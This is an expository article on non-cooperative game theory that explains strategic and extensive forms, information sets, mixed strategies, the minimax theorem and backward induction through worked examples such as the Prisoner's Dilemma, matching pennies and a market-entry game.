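# Strategic-form and extensive-form games: information sets, perfect recall and the existence of Nash equilibria

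## Two ways of writing down a game

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. A game has players, rules that fix what each player may do and know, and a payoff to each player for every way the game can end. Chess, poker, price competition between firms and an election campaign between two candidates are all games. In non-cooperative game theory, the players cannot make binding agreements. They may talk before the game starts, but Holzman stresses in *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* that they will keep to a joint plan only if doing so is rational for them.

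Mathematicians write games down in two standard ways. The strategic form, also called the normal form, lists the players, each player's strategies, and the payoffs from every combination of strategies. With two players it fits in a table. The extensive form is a tree of moves that shows the order of play and what each player knows when moving. The best-known theorem in game theory concerns the strategic form. The American mathematician John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has an equilibrium if the players may randomize. Whether players can always reach such an equilibrium by randomizing separately at each move in the tree depends on how well they remember what they did and knew earlier.

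### The strategic form

The Prisoner's Dilemma is small enough to write both ways. The police hold two suspects, with enough evidence to convict both of a minor offense but not of the major one. Each suspect can stay quiet or inform on the other ("fink"). A suspect who finks alone goes free while her partner serves the full sentence, and if both fink, both serve a moderate sentence. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, gives a suspect a payoff of 3 for finking alone, 2 when both stay quiet, 1 when both fink, and 0 for staying quiet alone.

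| | Player 2: Quiet | Player 2: Fink |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Quiet | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player 1: Fink | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 picks the row and player 2 the column. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

The general definition has the same parts as the table. A game in strategic form is a triple (N, (Sᵢ), (uᵢ)), where

- N is a set of players;
- Sᵢ is the set of strategies of player i, one such set for each player;
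- uᵢ is the payoff function of player i, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies (s₁, …, sₙ), one strategy per player.

For the two suspects, N = {1, 2}, S₁ = S₂ = {Quiet, Fink}, and u₁(Fink, Quiet) = 3. The game is finite if N and all the strategy sets are finite. Some games are infinite. In the model of competing producers that the French economist Antoine Cournot published in 1838, a firm's strategy is the quantity it produces, which can be any number from zero up.

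A strategic form does not show the order of moves. Osborne points out that the usual ways of solving such a game assume that each player commits to a choice before learning anyone else's. The form can still represent a game with many moves, because a strategy can be a plan such as "if she does this, I will do that", and the players choose their plans once, simultaneously.

If nothing in the game is random, only the order of the payoffs matters. Replacing 3, 2, 1, 0 with 100, 7, 6, −50 leaves each suspect's ranking of the four outcomes unchanged. Once chance enters, the sizes of the differences between payoffs matter too. Game theorists then treat payoffs as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so a player values a gamble at its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Sums of money usually can't serve as these utilities. For example, someone may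 prefer a million dollars for certain to a coin toss between three million and nothing. If her utility is 0 for nothing and 1 for one million, the coin toss must be worth less than 1 to her, so her utility for three million must be less than 2. These utilities already reflect her dislike of risk, so her choice between gambles depends only on their expected payoffs.

A table can describe a game with dice or cards in it because each cell contains expected payoffs. One of Holzman's examples begins with a lottery. With probability 1/4 the game ends at once with payoffs of 1 to player 1 and 0 to player 2, with probability 1/4 it ends with payoffs of 0 and 2, and with probability 1/2 player 1 chooses among three moves, after which player 2 replies. Suppose player 1 plans to choose the move *a*, and player 2 plans to answer it with *d*, giving payoffs of 1 and −1. Player 1's expected payoff is then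 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4, and player 2's is 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0. The cell for these two plans contains only "3/4, 0" and doesn't show the lottery.

### The extensive form

On a tree, the suspects' game looks like this:

```
                     Player 1
                    /        \
               Quiet          Fink
                /                \
         Player 2 - - - - - - - Player 2
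          /    \                 /    \
      Quiet    Fink          Quiet    Fink
       /          \            /         \
     2, 2        0, 3        3, 0       1, 1
```

Play starts at the top and runs down one branch at a time until it reaches an end. The dashed line marks the two positions that player 2 cannot tell apart, so she has to choose without knowing whether player 1 has kept quiet.

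A game in extensive form consists of these items.

- A finite set of players.
- A rooted tree. The nodes are the positions that can arise, the branches leading down from a node are the moves available there, and exactly one path leads from the starting node, the root, to any other node.
- An assignment of every node that is not an end to one of the players or to chance. A player's nodes are her decision nodes.
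- For each chance node, a probability for every branch that leaves it. Draws at different chance nodes are independent.
- For each player, a partition of her decision nodes into information sets, so that every node of hers lies in exactly one set. When play reaches a node, the player learns which information set it is in and nothing more.
- At every end of the tree, a payoff to each player.

The suspects' tree has no chance nodes. Player 1 has one information set containing one node, and player 2 has one information set containing two nodes.

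An information set is thus a set of one player's decision nodes that she cannot tell apart when she moves. All the nodes in a set must offer the same actions because, as Osborne explains, if the choices differed from node to node, the player could tell from them what had happened before. Suppose the police offered player 2 a third option, a deal with the prosecutor, only if player 1 had finked. Player 2 would then learn what player 1 had done by seeing whether the deal was available, so a dashed line could not correctly join her two nodes in the tree.

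In Holzman's definition, each information set comes with a list of labels, and at each node in the set every label corresponds to exactly one branch, a detail that drawings tend to hide. A player who does not know which node she is at can only choose a label, such as "Fink", and her actual node determines which branch that is. Harold Kuhn, the American mathematician who gave the tree its standard definition, also required that no play pass through the same information set twice, a condition that some later authors dropped.

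A game has perfect information if every information set contains a single node, so that each mover knows all earlier moves. Chess has perfect information, and so does backgammon, which involves chance but lets both players see the dice. Poker lacks it, as does Kriegspiel, a variant of chess in which neither player sees the other's moves. Holzman warns against confusing perfect information with complete information, which means that the players know the game's rules, probabilities and payoffs, and know that the others know them too. Experienced bridge players have complete but not perfect information, because they cannot see one another's cards. The definitions above assume complete information.

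The tree for the suspects' game has player 1 at the root, but this choice is arbitrary. Neither suspect effectively moves first, and a tree with player 2 at the root would describe the same situation. Some theorists see this as a reason to look for a different notation. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, observe that in Kuhn's tree the chronology comes first and the information second. They build instead on a model that the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed in 1971, which starts from what each decision maker can observe and derives an order of play from that, if one exists. Two simultaneous movers then have no information about each other, and neither has to be placed first. Readers can follow a play through a tree step by step, which probably explains why most of the literature still uses trees.

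### Strategies, best replies and equilibrium

A pure strategy is a complete plan that specifies one action at each of a player's information sets. In the suspects' game, each player has one information set with two actions, and so has two pure strategies, which form the rows of the table for one player and the columns for the other. The number of pure strategies grows quickly with the number of information sets. In Holzman's lottery example, player 2 has one information set with three actions and another with two, which gives her 3 × 2 = 6 pure strategies, even though she moves at most once in any play.

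Because a strategy is a complete plan, it specifies what a player would do even at points that her own earlier moves rule out. In one of Osborne's games, player 1 can end play immediately with X or continue with W, after which she may have to choose between Y and Z. She has four pure strategies: WY, WZ, XY and XZ. The last two differ only in what she would do if she had played W. Osborne suggests reading that part of the plan as what she would do if she played W by mistake, or as what the other player expects of her, but he concedes that both readings are strained in some games.

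A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, and the player draws from it once, before play. (A player can also randomize separately at each information set as she gets there, which is a behavior strategy; for players with perfect recall, who never forget what they knew or did, the two methods are equally powerful.) The players draw independently of one another, so the probability of any combination of pure strategies is the product of the separate probabilities. If player j uses the mixed strategy σⱼ, which gives the pure strategy sⱼ the probability σⱼ(sⱼ), the expected payoff of player i is

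uᵢ(σ₁, …, σₙ) = Σ σ₁(s₁) × σ₂(s₂) × … × σₙ(sₙ) × uᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ),

where the sum runs over all combinations (s₁, …, sₙ) of pure strategies.

Let player 1 stay quiet with probability p and player 2 with probability q. The four cells of the table then have probabilities pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q), and player 1 expects

2pq + 0 × p(1 − q) + 3(1 − p)q + 1 × (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 + 2q − p.

By symmetry, player 2's expected payoff is 1 + 2p − q. If both toss a fair coin, each expects 1.5, the average of the four payoffs. Because the players randomize independently, no choice of p and q puts probability 1/2 on both staying quiet and 1/2 on both finking. The outcomes in which only one finks have probabilities p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q, which are both zero only if each player uses a pure strategy. To split the probability evenly between both staying quiet and both finking, the players would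 have to base their choices on a coin toss they can both see.

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. Player 1's expected payoff, 1 + 2q − p, falls as p rises, whatever q is, so her best reply to any strategy of player 2 is p = 0, to fink for certain. Player 2's best reply to any strategy of player 1 is also to fink for certain.

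A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. That is, (σ₁*, …, σₙ*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every strategy σᵢ of hers, σᵢ* gives her at least as high a payoff as σᵢ when the others keep to their starred strategies. The suspects' game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both fink. Each gets 1, though both would get 2 by staying quiet. This is still an equilibrium because the definition rules out only gains from one player changing her strategy alone, not gains from several players changing theirs together.

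Nash (1951) noticed in *Non-Cooperative Games* that when the others' strategies are fixed, a player's payoff is linear in her own probabilities. A mixed strategy earns the weighted average of what its pure strategies earn, and an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. So a mixed strategy is a best reply exactly when every pure strategy it uses with positive probability is a best reply. To test for equilibrium, it is therefore enough to check that no player gains by switching to a pure strategy.

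A player who mixes in equilibrium must be indifferent among all the pure strategies she mixes, so, as Osborne remarks, she has no positive reason to use the equilibrium probabilities rather than others. In 1973 the economist John Harsanyi answered this objection by disturbing each player's payoffs slightly and letting only that player know the exact disturbance. In the disturbed game a player typically has a single best action, which depends on her private payoffs, so nobody needs to randomize. Her behavior still looks random to the others, who do not know those payoffs, and as the disturbances shrink to zero, the frequencies of her actions approach her probabilities in the mixed equilibrium of the original game. Harsanyi showed that almost every mixed equilibrium arises in this way. This seems a good defense of mixed equilibrium, though it moves the source of the randomness from the player's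 own choice to her opponents' ignorance of her payoffs.

Osborne also describes a setting in which players don't have to reason about each other. Each role in the game has a large population of people, who are paired at random again and again, so no one expects to meet the same opponent twice. If play settles down, each person knows from experience how people in the other roles behave and does the best she can against them, so the resulting pattern is a Nash equilibrium. The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium can then be the shares of a population that play each pure strategy, with each person playing the same one every time.

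### Where the two forms come from

Both forms go back to von Neumann (1928), *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele* ("On the theory of parlor games"). Kjeldsen (2001), *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, follows its construction closely. Von Neumann's first description of a game has all the ingredients of the extensive form except the tree. A game is a sequence of events, each with finitely many outcomes. Chance determines some events, with known probabilities, and players determine the rest. For each event determined by a player, the rules specify who decides and which earlier results that player knows. Payoff functions then fix each player's gain, and von Neumann required the gains to add up to zero.

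He then simplified this description. He defined a strategy as a complete plan for every situation that might arise. The plan takes into account what the player would know in each situation, so each player makes a single choice without knowing anyone else's. He merged all the chance events into one, so that two throws of a die, for instance, become one event with 36 outcomes. Finally, he replaced each player's gain with its expected value, which removed chance from the description. The result was the strategic form, which consists of a list of strategies for each player and a function from combinations of strategies to payoffs. Von Neumann maintained that the simplification lost no generality.

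With this machinery he proved that optimal strategies exist, once randomizing is allowed, in every finite two-player game whose payoffs add up to zero. He also gave a solution for three-player games of this kind, but he could not prove that optimal strategies exist for games with an arbitrary number of players. He returned to the subject in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), written with the economist Oskar Morgenstern. The book also gave conditions under which it makes sense to represent a person's preferences by expected payoffs, which the 1928 argument had taken for granted. It formally described games with moves using sets, where later authors draw trees. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Large extensive form games*, credit it with the idea of treating each position as the set of outcomes still possible from there, a set that shrinks as play goes on. In the suspects' game,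 the root would be the set of all four outcomes, and the node after player 1 keeps quiet would be the set of the two outcomes in which she does so.

In papers of 1950 and 1953, Kuhn replaced the sets with a drawing of a tree. He wrote that a geometrical model "clarifies the delicate problem of information". In his definition, as Heymann and colleagues summarize it, every node with alternatives is a move, the moves are divided among the players, and each player's moves are divided into information sets. A pure strategy is then a rule that picks an alternative at every move, with the same choice throughout an information set. Kuhn also suggested imagining a separate agent in charge of each information set, as if a player were a team whose members each act in one situation. Vohra (2015), in a tribute to Kuhn, credits him with inventing extensive games with information sets. That is fair for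 the tree, although von Neumann's rules of 1928 had already specified what each mover knows.

Kuhn and Nash were fellow students at Princeton, but Kuhn started from the extensive form and Nash from the strategic form. In his 1951 paper, Nash defined a game as a finite set of pure strategies and a payoff function for each player, with no mention of moves and no requirement that the payoffs add up to zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had based their theory of many-player games on coalitions, whereas Nash assumed that each player acts alone. Under these assumptions he proved that every finite game has an equilibrium. The result covers finite games on trees, since a finite tree gives each player only finitely many complete plans.

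## Matching pennies: what an information set says

In matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads up or tails up. Player 2, the matcher, wins 1 from player 1 if the coins match and loses 1 to him if they differ. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to zero, so the trees and tables below give only the matcher's payoff.

These rules do not specify whether the matcher sees player 1's coin before she puts down her own. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Representation of Games* cover both cases. The two game trees have the same nodes, moves and payoffs, and differ only in how they group the matcher's nodes into information sets.

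### The matcher sees the coin

```
                    Player 1
                   /        \
              Heads          Tails
               /                \
          Matcher              Matcher
          /     \              /     \
      Heads     Tails      Heads     Tails
       /           \        /           \
     +1            -1      -1            +1
```

Each of the matcher's two nodes is its own information set. A pure strategy specifies an action at each, so she has 2 × 2 = 4 pure strategies. In the table, HT means "heads if he shows heads, tails if he shows tails", and the other labels work the same way.

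| | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Heads | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 1: Tails | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The matcher always wins by playing HT, which copies the coin she sees. Player 1 then loses 1 whatever he does, so HT forms a Nash equilibrium with any of his strategies, pure or mixed.

### The matcher does not see the coin

If we now join the matcher's two nodes with a dashed line, they form one information set. She must choose the same action at both nodes, so HT and TH are no longer possible and her only strategies are "heads" and "tails".

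| | Matcher: Heads | Matcher: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Heads | 1 | −1 |
| Player 1: Tails | −1 | 1 |

With two actions at each of n information sets, a player has 2ⁿ pure strategies, so splitting one set into two doubles the number. Zhu and Pan (2019), in *ECE-GY 6263 Game Theory*, take the increase from two strategies to four as evidence that "knowledge is power", but add that more choice does not always help. In a zero-sum game, more choice can never hurt a player. The matcher who sees the coin can still ignore it, and player 1 has gained no new options. In other games it can hurt her, because the other player may exploit the fact that she will see his move. Suppose two friends want to spend the evening together, but he prefers the opera and she prefers football. If she will see whether he has bought an opera ticket, he can buy one and count on her to follow.

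With the coin hidden, matching pennies has no equilibrium in pure strategies. In each of the four cells, one player loses and would have won by turning over their coin.

An equilibrium in mixed strategies does exist. Let player 1 show heads with probability x. The matcher then expects x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1 from heads and 1 − 2x from tails. If x is above 1/2, her only best reply is always to show heads, but player 1 would then do better always to show tails, which contradicts x > 1/2. If x is below 1/2, the same argument works with heads and tails exchanged. So x = 1/2 in any equilibrium, and by the same reasoning the matcher also shows heads with probability 1/2. Neither player can gain by changing from these probabilities, so this is the game's only equilibrium.

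The calculation uses the indifference principle. A player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent among the pure strategies she mixes, so the other player's probabilities must give those strategies equal expected payoffs. The lecture slides *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations* call it odd that each player's probability depends on what makes the opponent indifferent.

Oddly, changing one player's payoffs can change only the other player's equilibrium strategy. Suppose a sponsor pays the matcher 2 extra when both coins show heads, and player 1's payoffs stay the same. (The game is then no longer zero-sum.) The matcher must still mix half and half to keep player 1 indifferent between heads and tails. If player 1 shows heads with probability x, the matcher now expects 3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1 from heads and 1 − 2x from tails, and these are equal at x = 1/3. Player 1 therefore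 shows heads less often than before, and the matcher's average payoff rises from 0 to 1/3.

### What a game is worth

The matcher gets 1 when she can see the coin, and 0 in equilibrium when it is hidden. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 justifies saying that the games are worth 1 and 0 to her.

Let u(σ₁, σ₂) be the matcher's expected payoff when player 1 uses the mixed strategy σ₁ and she uses σ₂. The theorem holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game, and it states that

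max over σ₂ of (min over σ₁ of u(σ₁, σ₂)) = min over σ₁ of (max over σ₂ of u(σ₁, σ₂)).

The left side is the most the matcher can guarantee herself on average, even if player 1 knows her probabilities and replies as well as he can. The right side is the lowest average player 1 can hold her to, even if she knows his probabilities. The two sides are equal, and the number v they share is called the value of the game. The game is "worth" v to the matcher in the sense that if she paid player 1 a fee of v for each round, both players would break even on average under optimal play.

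The theorem requires mixed strategies. In the hidden-coin game, a matcher restricted to pure strategies can guarantee herself only −1, because player 1 can always choose the other face. If player 1 is restricted to pure strategies instead, he can't keep her payoff below 1. When both players can mix, both values are 0.

The theorem also follows from Nash's later result that every finite game has an equilibrium. Let v be the matcher's payoff at any equilibrium (σ₁\*, σ₂\*). Her strategy is a best reply to σ₁\*, so she can't earn more than v against it, and player 1 can hold her to v. His strategy is a best reply to σ₂\*, so he can't push her below v when she plays it, and she can guarantee v. She can never guarantee more than the amount to which he can hold her, so both sides of the equation equal v.

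All equilibria of a zero-sum game therefore give the matcher the same payoff. Nash also noted that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, meaning that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so neither player has to guess which equilibrium the opponent has in mind.

The equilibrium strategy provides only a guarantee. *Why Markets are Inefficient* (2018), a paper that treats financial markets as a form of gambling, points out that if one player tosses a fair coin, the expected return is zero even when the other always chooses heads. Tossing a coin therefore does not exploit even a very predictable opponent. If player 1 announced that he would show heads with probability 0.75, the matcher could always choose heads instead of tossing a coin and earn 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 a round on average.

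### Who moves first

As in the suspects' game, it makes no difference which player stands at the root. With the matcher there, the hidden-coin tree looks like this:

```
                     Matcher
                    /        \
               Heads          Tails
                /                \
         Player 1 - - - - - - - Player 1
          /     \              /     \
      Heads     Tails      Heads     Tails
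       /           \        /           \
     +1            -1      -1            +1
```

In both trees, each player has one information set and two pure strategies. Each pair of strategies leads to the same payoff in one tree as in the other, so both trees produce the same 2-by-2 table and the same equilibrium. Narahari (2012), in *Extensive Form Games*, notes that both also represent the game in which the players put their coins down simultaneously, since neither can observe the other's choice. Simultaneous moves can be drawn as a tree by putting them in any order and hiding the earlier move from the later mover. Strass (2026), in *Games with Missing Information*, draws a penalty kick this way. The goalkeeper jumps at the root, and the kicker then chooses a side without knowing which way the keeper has gone.

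An information set describes what a player knows, not when she moves. The matcher can put her coin down a minute before or after player 1, and the game is the same as long as neither sees the other's coin.

Clocks can still give players information that the tree hides from them. Jakobsen, Sørensen and Conitzer (2015), in *Timeability of Extensive-Form Games*, describe a game in which a coin toss decides which of two players goes first. Each player guesses whether she went first, and a correct guess earns 1. In the tree, neither player can tell her two positions apart, so every strategy earns 1/2 on average. If the players have watches, the organizer can avoid giving anything away only by questioning each player at the same time at both nodes of her information set. This is impossible, because player 1's time has to come before player 2's on one branch and after it on the other.

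The organizer can come close by starting at a random moment. With N time slots, the first question comes in a random slot from 1 to N − 1, and the second comes in the next slot. A player then learns her position only when her question comes in slot 1 or slot N. With 101 slots, this happens to one of the players in 2 percent of plays. Jakobsen and colleagues proved that such approximations exist for every game in extensive form, but for some games the time needed grows so fast that nobody could play them. Matching pennies doesn't have this problem, because either player can move first in real time.

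Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2019), in *Behavioral Equivalence of Extensive Game Structures*, treat the exchange of simultaneous moves as a formal operation on trees. For finite trees with perfect recall and no chance moves, they show that two trees turn the same plans into the same plays, apart from the names of the moves, exactly when one can get from one tree to the other by two kinds of step: exchanging simultaneous moves, and merging or splitting consecutive moves of one player. They caution that real players may not regard the exchanged trees as the same situation, because only the first mover can fear being spied on.

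### The matcher catches a glimpse

Suppose player 1 moves first. With probability q the matcher sees his coin before she chooses, and with probability 1 − q she sees nothing. Both players know q, but player 1 cannot tell in advance whether she will see the coin. The MIT notes describe how to draw this uncertainty, with a chance move that determines whether the earlier action is observable.

```
                            Player 1
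                         /            \
                  Heads                  Tails
             Chance                          Chance
            /      \                        /      \
          q         1-q                 1-q          q
     Matcher         Matcher - - - - Matcher         Matcher
     /     \         /     \         /     \         /     \
    H       T       H       T       H       T       H       T
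   +1      -1      +1      -1      -1      +1      -1      +1
```

The matcher has three information sets. The far-left node is one, where she has seen heads, and the far-right node is another, where she has seen tails. The dashed line joins the two middle nodes into the third, where she has seen nothing. She has two actions at each set, so she has 2³ = 8 pure strategies. Six of them fail to copy the coin in at least one of the cases where she has seen it, and changing them to copy it never lowers her payoff. The other two differ only in what she does when she has seen nothing.

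| | Copy if seen, otherwise heads | Copy if seen, otherwise tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Heads | 1 | 2q − 1 |
| Player 1: Tails | 2q − 1 | 1 |

The entry 2q − 1 equals q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1), because she wins if she glimpses the coin and loses if she has to guess.

If the matcher sees player 1's coin with probability q, the game is worth q to her. By copying what she sees and tossing a fair coin when she sees nothing, she expects q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, whatever player 1 does. If player 1 tosses a fair coin, she wins at most 1 when she sees it and averages 0 when she doesn't, so she cannot expect more than q. The value therefore rises linearly from 0 when the coin is always hidden (q = 0) to 1 when it is always in view (q = 1). For example, a matcher who sees the coin 30 percent of the time should pay up to 0.30 a round to play.

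A different information structure can have the same value. Suppose the matcher always sees the coin, but in poor light, so that what she sees is right with probability 0.65. She has two information sets, "looks like heads" and "looks like tails", and each contains two nodes because the coin may be either way up. She has four pure strategies. If she trusts her eyes, she earns 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 on average whatever player 1 does, and she cannot do better if he tosses a fair coin. *Leveraging Noisy Observations in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) studies games of this type, in which one player observes the other's action through a noisy channel. The two extreme cases are a channel that reveals nothing and a channel without noise.

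### What an information set leaves out

The tree with the glimpse does not show whether player 1 notices the matcher peeking, because a tree assigns a player information sets only at the nodes where that player moves, and player 1 has no further move. Kovarik and Lisy (2019), in *Problems with the EFG formalism*, suggest a literal reading of such trees, in which each player enters the room when his turn starts, hears from a referee what he is allowed to know, moves, and leaves.

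One of Kovarik and Lisy's examples is an unfair version of matching pennies. The referee picks at random which player to ask first and tells neither of them the order. He hates people who choose heads, so if the first player chooses heads, he tells the second. Kovarik and Lisy ask whether a player can tell that the referee has betrayed him. We cannot answer this from the standard tree, because the betrayed player has no move left.

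The omission makes no difference to the equilibria of these games, since a player can't act on what she learns after her last move. It matters more to people writing programs for large games such as poker, who want to break a game into smaller parts according to what all the players have publicly seen. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, show that one cannot in general recover this public information from the standard tree. They propose starting from a model in which every player receives private and public observations after every move, and deriving the tree from it. Battigalli and Generoso (2024), in *Information flows and memory in games*, make the related criticism that an information set describes the information a player has retained, which mixes what the rules let her learn with how well she remembers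 it.

An information set also contains no probabilities. At the dashed line the matcher knows that the coin is heads or tails, but the description of the game doesn't specify how likely each is. Those probabilities come from player 1's strategy. If a machine tossed the first coin instead, the 50/50 odds would be part of the rules. The MIT notes even interpret a player's mixed strategy as the other players' beliefs about what that player will do.

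The matcher's beliefs may not be 50/50 when one side of the coin is easier to see. *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2024) considers a case in which one of a player's two actions is harder to observe than the other. In matching pennies, suppose the matcher glimpses the coin half the time when it shows heads and never when it shows tails. She still has the information sets "saw heads" and "saw nothing", but seeing nothing now makes tails more likely. If player 1 tosses a fair coin, the probability that it shows heads and she sees nothing is 1/4, and the probability that it shows tails is 1/2. After seeing nothing, she should therefore believe the coin shows tails with probability (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3 and choose tails. She wins 1/4 on average from the glimpses and 1/4 from the guesses, 1/2 in all.

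Player 1 can do better by showing heads with probability 2/3, even though heads is the side the matcher might see. Unseen heads and tails then each have probability 1/3, so when she has seen nothing, the two are equally likely and her guess earns nothing on average. Her expected payoff is therefore 1/3, all of it from the glimpses. She can guarantee 1/3 by choosing heads with probability 1/3 when she has seen nothing, so 1/3 is the value of the game. Her information set is the same as before, but her belief in tails falls from 2/3 to 1/2 because player 1 has changed his strategy.

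## A market-entry game: turning a tree into a table, and what the table leaves out

Unlike matching pennies, the next game has no hidden moves, but a plan for a situation that never arises can decide the result. One firm, the incumbent, has a market to itself. A second firm, the entrant, can stay out or enter. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either fights, say with a price war, or accommodates the entrant and shares the market. The first number at each endpoint of the tree is the entrant's payoff.

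```
            Entrant
           /       \
        Out         In
        /             \
     0, 2          Incumbent
                   /       \
               Fight     Accommodate
                /             \
            -1, -1           1, 1
```

### From the tree to the table

The same procedure turns any finite tree into a table.

1. List each player's information sets and the actions available at each.
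2. Write down all of each player's pure strategies.
3. For each combination of pure strategies, trace the play from the root. At a player's node, take the branch that her strategy names. At a chance node, follow every branch. The probability of an end is the product of the chance probabilities along the path to it, or zero if the strategies lead elsewhere.
4. Multiply each player's payoff at every end by the probability of that end, add up the products, and enter the sum in the cell.

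Each firm has one information set with two actions, so the table is small.

| | Incumbent: Fight | Incumbent: Accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant: In | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Entrant: Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Step 2 requires an action even at information sets that the player's own earlier choice rules out. These actions matter because other players' decisions can depend on them. Suppose that an entrant facing a price war can either Stay, with the payoffs −1 and −1 as before, or Quit, which cuts its loss to 1/2 and leaves the incumbent with 3/2. The entrant would Quit, so the incumbent would fight and earn 3/2 rather than the 1 it gets by accommodating. The entrant therefore expects −1/2 from coming in, and stays out. Its complete plan is "Out, but Quit if I were in and the incumbent fought". If the plan were "Out, but Stay", the incumbent would do better to accommodate, and the entrant would have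 no good reason to stay out.

In the table for this longer game, however, "Out, Quit" and "Out, Stay" produce identical rows. The two strategies are outcome-equivalent: whatever the incumbent does, both reach each end of the tree with the same probability. Merging each group of outcome-equivalent strategies into one gives the reduced strategic form.

| | Incumbent: Fight | Incumbent: Accommodate |
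|---|---|---|
| Entrant: Out | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Entrant: In, Stay | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |
| Entrant: In, Quit | −1/2, 3/2 | 1, 1 |

Van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium* that the merged table no longer specifies what the incumbent believes an entrant that chose Out would have done if it had entered.

Authors differ on which strategies to merge. Demichelis, Ritzberger and Swinkels (2002), in *The Simple Geometry of Perfect Information Games*, merge strategies that lead to the same ends, and note that others merge strategies that give the same payoffs. The two rules differ only if payoffs at different ends tie. *Robust Equilibria in Generic Extensive form Games* (2024) also deletes any pure strategy that is equivalent to a mixture of others. Letting the entrant in the original game toss a coin to decide whether to enter would add a row with payoffs −1/2, 1/2 against Fight and 1/2,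 3/2 against Accommodate. That row is the average of the other two, so the 2024 rule deletes it.

### An equilibrium that rests on an empty threat

Suppose the entrant comes in with probability p and the incumbent plans to fight with probability f. If the entrant comes in, the incumbent gets 2 more by accommodating than by fighting, so its average gain from accommodating is 2p. The entrant's expected payoff is −f + (1 − f) = 1 − 2f from In and 0 from Out.

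If p is above 0, the incumbent's only best reply is to accommodate. The entrant then earns 1 by coming in, so p must be 1, and the equilibrium is (In, Accommodate). If p is 0, the incumbent never has to act on its plan, so every f is a best reply. Staying out is a best reply for the entrant when 1 − 2f is at most 0, so Out is in equilibrium with any f of at least 1/2.

The game thus has infinitely many equilibria but only two equilibrium outcomes. Kreps and Wilson (1982) proved in *Sequential Equilibria* that for any tree and almost all payoffs at its ends, the number of equilibrium outcomes is finite.

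In the equilibria with Out, the incumbent's plan to fight keeps the entrant away. But if the entrant did come in, fighting would cost the incumbent 2, and nothing binds it to the plan, so the threat is empty. The plan can still be part of a Nash equilibrium because Nash equilibrium compares strategies before play starts, and planning to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff if the entrant stays out. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, credit Reinhard Selten with the key insight, in 1965, that unreasonable expectations about two players can each make the other look rational. Here, the entrant stays out because it expects a price war, and the incumbent's plan to fight looks rational only because the entrant stays out.

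If the incumbent could commit itself, for instance by signing a contract that penalized it for accommodating, the game would be different, with signing the contract as a move before the entrant's in the tree.

### Backward induction

The remedy is to solve the tree from its ends. If the incumbent has to move, it gets 1 by accommodating and −1 by fighting, so it accommodates. The entrant can therefore replace the incumbent's node with the payoffs 1, 1. It then compares 1 from entering with 0 from staying out, and enters. This procedure, called backward induction, also gives a proof of a general theorem.

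*Every finite game with perfect information has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies.*

The proof is by induction on the number of nodes at which a player or chance moves. If there are none, the theorem is trivial because nobody has a choice to make. Otherwise, we assume that it holds for all smaller trees and remove the root, which leaves several smaller trees. Since every information set is a single node, none spans two of these trees, so each tree is a game in its own right. By assumption, each has a pure-strategy equilibrium, and we fix one in each.

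If chance moves at the root, each player's payoff in the whole game is a weighted average of her payoffs in the smaller trees. She can't raise any of these by changing her strategy, so she can't raise the average. If a player moves at the root, let her choose the branch whose tree gives her the highest equilibrium payoff. Any other strategy leads into one of the trees, where she gets at most her equilibrium payoff for that tree, which is no more than she already gets. The other players can't gain by changing their strategies either, because they already play best replies in the tree she chose, and play never reaches the other trees. The combined strategies are therefore an equilibrium, which completes the proof.

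Kuhn proved the theorem for all games of this type in his 1953 paper, and the best-known earlier result concerns chess. In chess the payoffs are 1, 0 and −1 for a win, a draw and a loss, so the game is zero-sum and, as in matching pennies, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game. Since an equilibrium in pure strategies exists, the value is one of those three numbers. Hence either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw, but the argument does not show which of these is true.

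The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published this statement about chess in 1913. Many writers, including Van Damme, also credit him with backward induction, but according to MacTutor's *Mathematics and Chess*, this is folklore. Zermelo allowed chess games to go on forever and counted these as draws, whereas backward induction starts from the end of a game and so can't be applied to an endless one. According to a chronology of game theory from UCLA (2017), Zermelo's paper contained no proof of the theorem, and the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár gave the first.

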